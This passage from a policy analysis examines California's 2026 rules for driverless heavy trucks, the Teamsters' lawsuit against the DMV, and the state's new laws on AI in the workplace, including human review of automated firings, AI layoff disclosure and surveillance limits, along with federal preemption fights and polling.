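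Only 200,000 of the resulting million miles have to be in California, according to the law firm Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Ten trucks that each drove 2,000 miles a week could cover that distance in ten weeks. The harder condition may be the "safety case", a document in which the company must use evidence to show that its vehicle is safe in at least 14 areas. The DMV will judge this document, whereas the federal government only encourages companies to submit safety assessments and does not approve them. The DMV can refuse a commercial permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk" of accidents, but the rules do not define that term.

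The Teamsters did get part of what they had wanted from AB 316. Manufacturers must now report collisions, system failures, hard braking and miles traveled. Police can cite a company when its vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet or the weather in which it drives. But the rules let a company remove the operator once it meets the DMV's conditions, without a study of jobs or a vote in the Legislature.

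In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak, which both develop self-driving trucks, received the first permits to test them (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the new rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). The DMV's testing sequence starts with a driver in the truck.

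### Would an operator make the trucks safer?

Supporters of a human-operator requirement have relied mostly on evidence about robotaxis. In 2023 Aguiar-Curry told senators that there was "absolutely no reason" to think driverless trucks would avoid the problems seen in San Francisco, and pointed out that the trucks are far heavier and faster. Transport Topics' *Driverless Trucks Face Regulatory Opposition in California* noted that Cruise and Waymo considered their taxis safer than human drivers. Neither side can use the robotaxi record to predict truck safety with much confidence. A truck on a highway encounters fewer pedestrians and double-parked cars, but it needs much more room to stop and does more damage in a crash.

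Driverless trucks have a short safety record. Aurora began commercial trips without a human driver in Texas in spring 2025. Early in 2026 it reported about 250,000 driverless miles, with no collision that it attributed to its system. For much of that time an observer sat in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for one. Aurora said the observer did not operate the truck and was not needed for safety.

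A million miles of testing, which the DMV requires, cannot show that autonomous trucks are less deadly than human drivers, even if no one is killed. Large trucks in the United States have fewer than two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Even at a rate of two, a fleet of ordinary trucks would have only about a 2 percent chance of a fatal crash in a million miles. A company would need about 150 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95 percent confident that its rate was below two per 100 million. Minor collisions and hard braking happen far more often, so the DMV's new data on them should give earlier warning of a bad system.

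Uncertainty about the technology does not by itself prove that an operator would help. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone. People are bad at monitoring a machine when they almost never have to intervene, and they have less to do as the system improves. An operator is more reliably useful after something goes wrong, for example to move a stalled truck or deal with the police. The case for requiring one is therefore good while a system is new and fails often. It weakens as evidence of safe driving builds up, which is why AB 316 included a review. But the bill tied the end of the requirement to dates and votes instead of a safety standard that a company could meet.

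### How many jobs are at stake?

Teamsters California, the union's state organization, wrote in its 2026 lawsuit that self-driving trucks could "eventually wipe out the jobs of more than 200,000 employee semi-truck drivers" in the state. That is close to the total number of employees who drive heavy trucks in California, union and non-union, so it is an estimate of how many drivers might be exposed. The union gave no date for the job losses.

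In the lawsuit, the union adds that the change "could also" affect a similarly large number of self-employed people who drive commercial vehicles of 10,001 to 25,999 pounds (quoted in Top Mark Funding's *Teamsters Sues California DMV Over Autonomous Trucking Rules*). Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, reported the combined figure as around 400,000 possible job losses. That overstates the union's claim about the second group, many of whom drive smaller trucks on local routes that are harder to automate. The figure of a quarter of a million matches the membership of Teamsters California, which has over 250,000 members in several industries.

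Independent research suggests fewer job losses, at least in the first wave of automation. The sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated in 2018 that driverless trucks put about 294,000 long-distance driving jobs at risk nationwide. He expected companies to automate highway driving first and leave local driving to people. If he is right, California would at first lose only a fraction of its 200,000 jobs, though the new local jobs might pay less than the old ones.

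Trucking companies reply that they cannot find enough drivers. William Hall, who owns a trucking firm at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 News in *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* that the technology would provide more jobs and that finding and keeping drivers was usually a firm's biggest problem. Large long-distance carriers lose many drivers every year, so they could automate for some time without layoffs by leaving vacancies open. But drivers who quit one carrier often join another, and they will have fewer places to go if all carriers automate. A shortage also gives drivers reason to expect higher pay, and automation would remove that reason even if nobody were laid off.

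The DMV was the most optimistic. According to the Teamsters' complaint, it said its rules were unlikely to eliminate any jobs in California. That forecast is reasonable for the first year, since companies have to test with drivers aboard and may even hire some, but it is not credible after that, because the final permit is meant to let companies carry freight without drivers.

### The lawsuit of August 2026

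Teamsters California sued the DMV and the state's Department of Finance in Alameda County Superior Court on August 5, 2026, over the procedure the DMV used to adopt its rules. California's Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to prepare a detailed study, called a standardized regulatory impact assessment, before it adopts a "major" regulation. A regulation is major if its economic impact, counting benefits as well as costs, is more than $50 million in a year. The DMV estimated a cost of $5.8 million and did not prepare the study.

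The Teamsters put the rules' direct costs at almost $288 million in the first year and the total, with indirect costs, at almost $576 million, as Riquelmy reported in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. These figures come from what self-driving truck companies would spend on buildings, trucks, technicians and test drivers to enter California, not from drivers losing their jobs. The union is in the odd position of arguing that the rules will bring a lot of investment into the state, but the argument makes legal sense because job losses would come too late to count toward the first year. The DMV's best reply may be that nobody forces companies to spend this money, so it is not a cost of the regulation. The union can answer that the spending was illegal or pointless before the rules changed.

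In the R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), Mark Dalton conceded that the suit's procedural complaint "may have merit" but argued that the Teamsters were using a missing study to restore the ban. He also argued that the union's founders had adapted to the automobile by organizing its drivers. The Teamsters want the court to cancel the current rules, forbid the DMV to enforce them, and declare them a major regulation. That declaration would oblige the DMV to carry out the study before adopting the rules again, although Dalton wrote that the suit does not ask for the study.

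Teamsters California (2026) went further in its press release and accused the DMV of denying the public meaningful input. The accusation is only partly fair, because the DMV took public comments in spring 2025 and again in December, when it published *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles* (2025). People could object to driverless trucks, but without the study they had no official estimate of the economic effects.

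The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. A victory would bring back the old ban, which is stricter than the human-operator requirement, but the ban might not last. The DMV could complete the study and adopt the same rules again, unless a new governor told it not to.

### The next governor, and Congress

Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, won the election for governor in November 2026 and takes office on January 4, 2027. He wrote in March that "trucks still need drivers", though according to Bonk he did so only after unions pressured him. Teamsters California reported in August that he had committed to reversing the DMV's truck rules. The promise is notable because he made few policy commitments as a candidate, according to LAist's *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor* (2026).

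Becerra could have the DMV repeal the rules, but a repeal would require the same procedure as adopting them. If opening the market is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, as the Teamsters argue, closing it might also be a major regulation that requires a study. A statute would be more secure, because a later governor could not undo it through the DMV. It would take only a simple majority in the Legislature for a third version of Aguiar-Curry's bill and a governor willing to sign it. The union cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring an operator on self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles.

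The Teamsters have had similar trouble elsewhere. Colorado's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to require a licensed commercial driver in autonomous commercial vehicles, but Governor Jared Polis, also a Democrat, vetoed it. Kentucky legalized driverless vehicles in 2024 but required a person in trucks over 62,000 pounds until July 31, 2026. Texas, where Aurora started, does not require anyone aboard. A requirement in a single state is weaker as a result, since developers can test in Texas and wait. But they cannot serve California's ports without driving in California, which gives the state more leverage than most.

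Congress could remove that leverage through federal preemption. In July 2025, Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would let autonomous trucks operate between states with nobody aboard and would override conflicting state laws. If Congress adopted Fong's approach, a human-operator law signed by Becerra could no longer keep a person in trucks that cross state lines. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, promised after the DMV's decision to keep fighting for the legislation Newsom had vetoed, according to Safety+Health's *New California DMV regs permit large driverless trucks*.

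## What have unions won and lost in laws on workplace AI?

The unions won their largest victory on September 30, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed four bills sponsored by the California Labor Federation, three of them jointly with the Teamsters. The new laws require a person to check some automated firings, make employers disclose layoffs caused by AI, and ban a few kinds of surveillance. To get them, the unions gave up advance notice of AI systems, protection for contractors, and workers' right to sue. In Congress, unions have mostly defended states' power to pass such laws.

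### From SB 7 to SB 947

Legislators had weakened State Senator Jerry McNerney's first attempt, Senate Bill (SB) 7, by the time it reached Governor Newsom in 2025. An earlier version, posted on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, gave workers 30 days to appeal an automated decision, and gave employers 14 business days to respond and 21 to correct a mistake. Legislators removed the right to appeal before the final vote, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

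Newsom vetoed SB 7. In his veto message, printed in the California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he objected that the bill required notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and restricted the use of customer ratings, which he said can help employers reward good work. He also wanted to assess the rules on automated decisions that the state's privacy agency was about to issue before signing a new law. The Legislature did not override the veto, and McNerney tried again with SB 947 in 2026.

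The table compares the final text of SB 7, from LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), with the law in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | If the employer relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone, a person reviews its output and any other relevant information. | A person must corroborate the output. If that fails, the employer may not use it. |
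| Notice | 30 days before a system goes into use, and again with a decision based mainly on it. The employer also keeps a list of its systems. | Only with a decision based mainly on the system |
| Access to data | A copy of the worker's own data from the past 12 months | A "meaningful, objective description" of the data |
| Appeal | None | None |
| Coverage | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only, with exceptions for some federal aviation and defense work |
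| Enforcement | The state Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor; $500 penalty | The same, at $500 per violation, but the employer must prove that it complied |

California's SB 947 is stricter than SB 7 on human review. The AFL-CIO's eight principles do not specify whether a person should check a decision beforehand or only on appeal, and SB 947 requires the check beforehand. But the reviewer may corroborate the result with the same data the software used, so a fault in the data could go unnoticed.

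Dropping contractors from the bill matters most to people who work through apps. Amendments summarized in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation" (a company closing a driver's or courier's account). An earlier amendment had removed workers' right to sue for damages.

SB 7 would have forbidden employers to use software to predict whether a worker would exercise a legal right, such as joining a union. SB 947 instead forbids them to "predict and take adverse action", so a prediction alone does not violate it.

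The revisions met Newsom's first two objections but not his third. The privacy agency's rules on automated decisions do not bind employers until January 2027, so he signed SB 947 before he could see how they worked. His political situation may explain the signing better than the bill's text does. Austin (2026), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, reported that he signed on his last day to act on bills before leaving office, criticized President Trump for the lack of federal regulation, and would not rule out running for president in 2028.

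### A worker flagged for dismissal

Suppose the insurer with 200 claims handlers is in California and has no union. Its software ranks one handler last because she closes few claims, and recommends dismissing her. She handles house fires, which take longer than broken windows.

Under the law before SB 947, an insurer can dismiss an employee solely on software's recommendation. California employers can generally fire people without giving a reason, unless the motive is illegal, such as discrimination or retaliation. Nobody has to check the software's ranking, and the employee may never learn that software was involved. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will give employees of larger companies some rights to information about automated decisions.

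SB 947 applies from July 1, 2027, and requires a manager to examine the software's recommendation before the insurer acts on it. If he finds from the employee's files that the ranking ignores the difficulty of her claims, the insurer may not use it. If he only confirms that she closed few claims, the insurer will probably argue that he has corroborated the result. It must then tell her in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision, and name a contact. She can ask for a description of her data, but she has no right to a second review.

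She can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who can choose whether to investigate. The insurer must then prove either that it followed the law or that it did not rely primarily on the software. This helps her, because the evidence is on the insurer's computers. The $500 penalty is much less than a month's salary, although a court can add punitive damages and legal fees if the commissioner or a prosecutor sues.

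The weakest point is the word "primarily", which the law does not define. An insurer that calls the software one factor among several will not send her a notice, and without one she has little reason to suspect a violation. With SB 7's advance notice, she would have known that the system existed.

### Layoffs, bathrooms and emotions

SB 951 adds to what California employers must disclose about layoffs. The state already required 60 days' notice when a workplace with at least 75 employees lays off 50 or more within 30 days. The insurer's plan to cut 60 jobs would require notice under that rule, though probably not under federal law. According to GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the notice must now give the number and type of jobs affected, the tasks the technology will take over and the kind of system. The state will publish quarterly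 summaries and must report by January 2028 on AI's effects on hiring.

The bill was originally much stronger. The March 2026 version described in the California Senate's *SB 951* (2026) would have required 90 days' notice, banned employers from discharging the affected workers during that time, and made companies tell the government when AI led them to stop hiring for a job. The final law does not delay layoffs. Its value is in the data it collects, which policymakers lack, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) pointed out. New York's experience suggests the data may be poor. The state added a question about automation to its layoff form in March 2025, and almost no employer answered yes in the first year.

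Assembly Bill (AB) 1331 lost more of its provisions than any of the other bills. The introduced version, as described in LegiPlex's *California Assembly Bill AB1331* (2025), would have banned monitoring in bathrooms, locker rooms, break rooms, cafeterias and lactation rooms, and restricted it in workers' homes and cars. Employers would have had to switch off monitoring tools during breaks and could not have required workers to have implants. The bill would also have covered contractors and let workers sue over retaliation.

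The California law described in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) protects employees from surveillance only in bathrooms. They may leave tracking devices outside unless they have to remain reachable during breaks, and an employer can still require a badge that has no camera, microphone or built-in AI. The original bill would have stopped employers from collecting data on how often workers used the bathroom, but the final version lets them check entry and exit. California has banned audio and video recording in workplace restrooms since 1999, so workers mainly gain protection from other devices, such as location trackers.

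AB 1883 forbids employers to use AI surveillance to infer employees' emotions or to collect neural data, which it defines as measurements of nervous system activity (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). A call center could still record and count calls, but it could not use software to judge from workers' voices whether they were angry. According to the California Assembly's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), the May version of the bill also covered inferences from the way people walk and inferences about whether they were engaging in legally protected activity. The removal of the clause on protected activity was the second time in a year that unions lost a chance to stop software from predicting who might organize.

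### Were these laws the first of their kind?

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) and the governor, in a release carried by Newsroom America as *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), both called the laws "first-in-the-nation". The claim is strongest for AB 1883, though the European Union has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025. It is also reasonable for SB 947's rule that a person must corroborate a dismissal before it happens. A law Colorado passed in 2024 offered human review of harmful AI decisions, including employment decisions, but only on appeal.

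The claim is wrong for AB 1331. Connecticut has for decades banned electronic surveillance of employees in restrooms, locker rooms and lounges, so it protects more spaces than California now does. SB 951 goes further than New York's form, but it was not the first attempt to count AI layoffs. Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO overstated the case when she called California the first state to pass "meaningful legislation on AI in the workplace", because Illinois banned discriminatory AI in hiring and firing in 2024. HRKatha, a human resources news site, noted that Illinois also limits AI analysis of video interviews and that Maryland restricts facial recognition.

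Less publicized California laws do more to protect jobs. By the federation's account, Newsom also signed SB 928, which prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be people. AB 1609, sponsored by the Communications Workers of America, requires businesses to provide a human customer service representative within 15 minutes of a request. These unions asked for more than the AFL-CIO does in its principles, but each did so for only one kind of work. Two of the three laws apply to public institutions, which cannot move to another state.

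### What employers objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). CalChamber (2025) had earlier objected to SB 7's "sweeping approach". State Senator Steven Choi made the fullest argument against SB 7 in his letter to Governor Newsom, *Veto Request* (2025). He objected that the bill regulated low-risk software, covered contractors, and applied even when people took part in decisions.

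Choi's objection to the bills' breadth has some merit. Both bills count ordinary data analytics that produce a score as an automated decision system, so a simple sales ranking could qualify. SB 7 would have required employers to give notice of such a ranking if it affected pay or schedules. SB 947's review and notice duties apply only when an employer relies mainly on the ranking to discipline or dismiss someone, and a careful employer would have a manager check such a decision anyway.

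He also thought it unfair that a union contract could waive the rules. Both bills allow a waiver only if the contract protects workers from "algorithmic management". The waiver does give unions an advantage, because an employer that wants to be exempt from the law must offer them something in exchange.

The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) warned that AB 1883 severely restricted productivity monitoring and let employees sue. However, the final text does not restrict productivity monitoring. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* reported that amendments had removed the right to sue, but the law still has a clause about penalties that "an employee" may recover. Courts may have to decide what that clause means.

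Supporters replied that the harm was already happening. In their letter on SB 7, published by the digital rights group EFF (2025), they cited Amazon warehouse workers fired based on an opaque algorithm. That is a good argument for requiring review, but a weaker one for requiring notices about every scheduling tool. Newsom made roughly the same distinction.

### Results in other states

New York's unions won more protection for state employees than for private-sector workers. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024 requires human oversight of automated systems at state agencies and protects state employees from being displaced by those systems. The broader BOSS Act, which would also have limited electronic monitoring and automated decisions by private employers, expired at the end of that year without passing.

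In Washington State, unions supported a bill to let public employees bargain over their employers' use of AI. The House passed it in 2025, but the Senate did not vote on it that year. Colorado's unions belonged to the coalition that supported the state's 2024 law on AI decisions. Technology companies and Governor Jared Polis wanted the law changed, and in August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. In Massachusetts, Lynch was still asking legislators to act when California's bills became law.

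### Federal preemption

Congress could undo all these state laws. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters lobbied against the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

The unions opposed the moratorium, which failed, but other opponents probably mattered more. Republicans controlled the Senate and had little reason to follow the AFL-CIO. They also heard from 17 Republican governors, who defended the states' authority, and from a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general. Child-safety groups warned that the moratorium would block laws protecting children online. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise on the moratorium at the last moment, citing concerns about children, musicians and other creators. Unions represent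 many musicians, but no one has shown that union lobbying changed her vote.

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal to Congress to override them. The proposal was to spare laws on child safety, but the order made no such exception for employment laws, so child-safety groups had won a concession from a Republican administration that unions had not.

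In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward a draft on federal preemption. A national standard that stopped states from adding protections would fail the condition that the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute and its allies had set that spring, even if the standard's own protections were good.

On September 29, the day before Newsom signed the California bills, Trump announced a voluntary accord under which technology leaders would regulate themselves. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. From January 2027, a bill to override state laws will need Democratic votes, and a bill the unions favor will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Congress or a federal court could still block SB 947 before it takes effect in July.

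### Money and the midterm campaign

The AI industry has more money to spend on politics than unions. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, raised about $125 million in 2025, largely from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Meta put $20 million into a separate California group that year. In Washington, Meta alone spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, while all US unions together spend roughly $50 million in a typical year, which covers pensions, health care, trade and all their other issues.

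The industry is not united, however. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. Unions also have resources that these figures leave out, such as members who knock on doors and vote. Shuler said the California bills passed despite "millions of dollars spent to defeat them", though she gave no total. The spending may still have helped to narrow the bills. The midterm results are weaker evidence of union strength, because voters had many reasons unrelated to AI to choose Democrats.

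### What the public thinks

The unions say that workers of both parties want these protections. The AFL-CIO survey that Shuler cited in 2026 found 95 percent of workers opposed to AI in decisions on hiring, firing and pay. A random sample of about 1,200 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain such a lopsided result. The wording of the question might explain it. As Shuler described the question, it combined all three decisions and did not separate software that advises a manager from software that decides alone. The AFL-CIO was also campaigning on the issue.

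The Pew Research Center, which does not campaign, asked 11,004 US adults more specific questions in December 2022. Seventy-one percent opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision, and 7 percent favored it. The poll is old and surveyed all adults, not just workers, but it supports the unions' general claim. Seventy percent opposed using AI to analyze employees' facial expressions, while 51 percent opposed using it to track when office workers were at their desks. California's legislators made a similar distinction when they banned emotion recognition but left ordinary productivity tracking alone.
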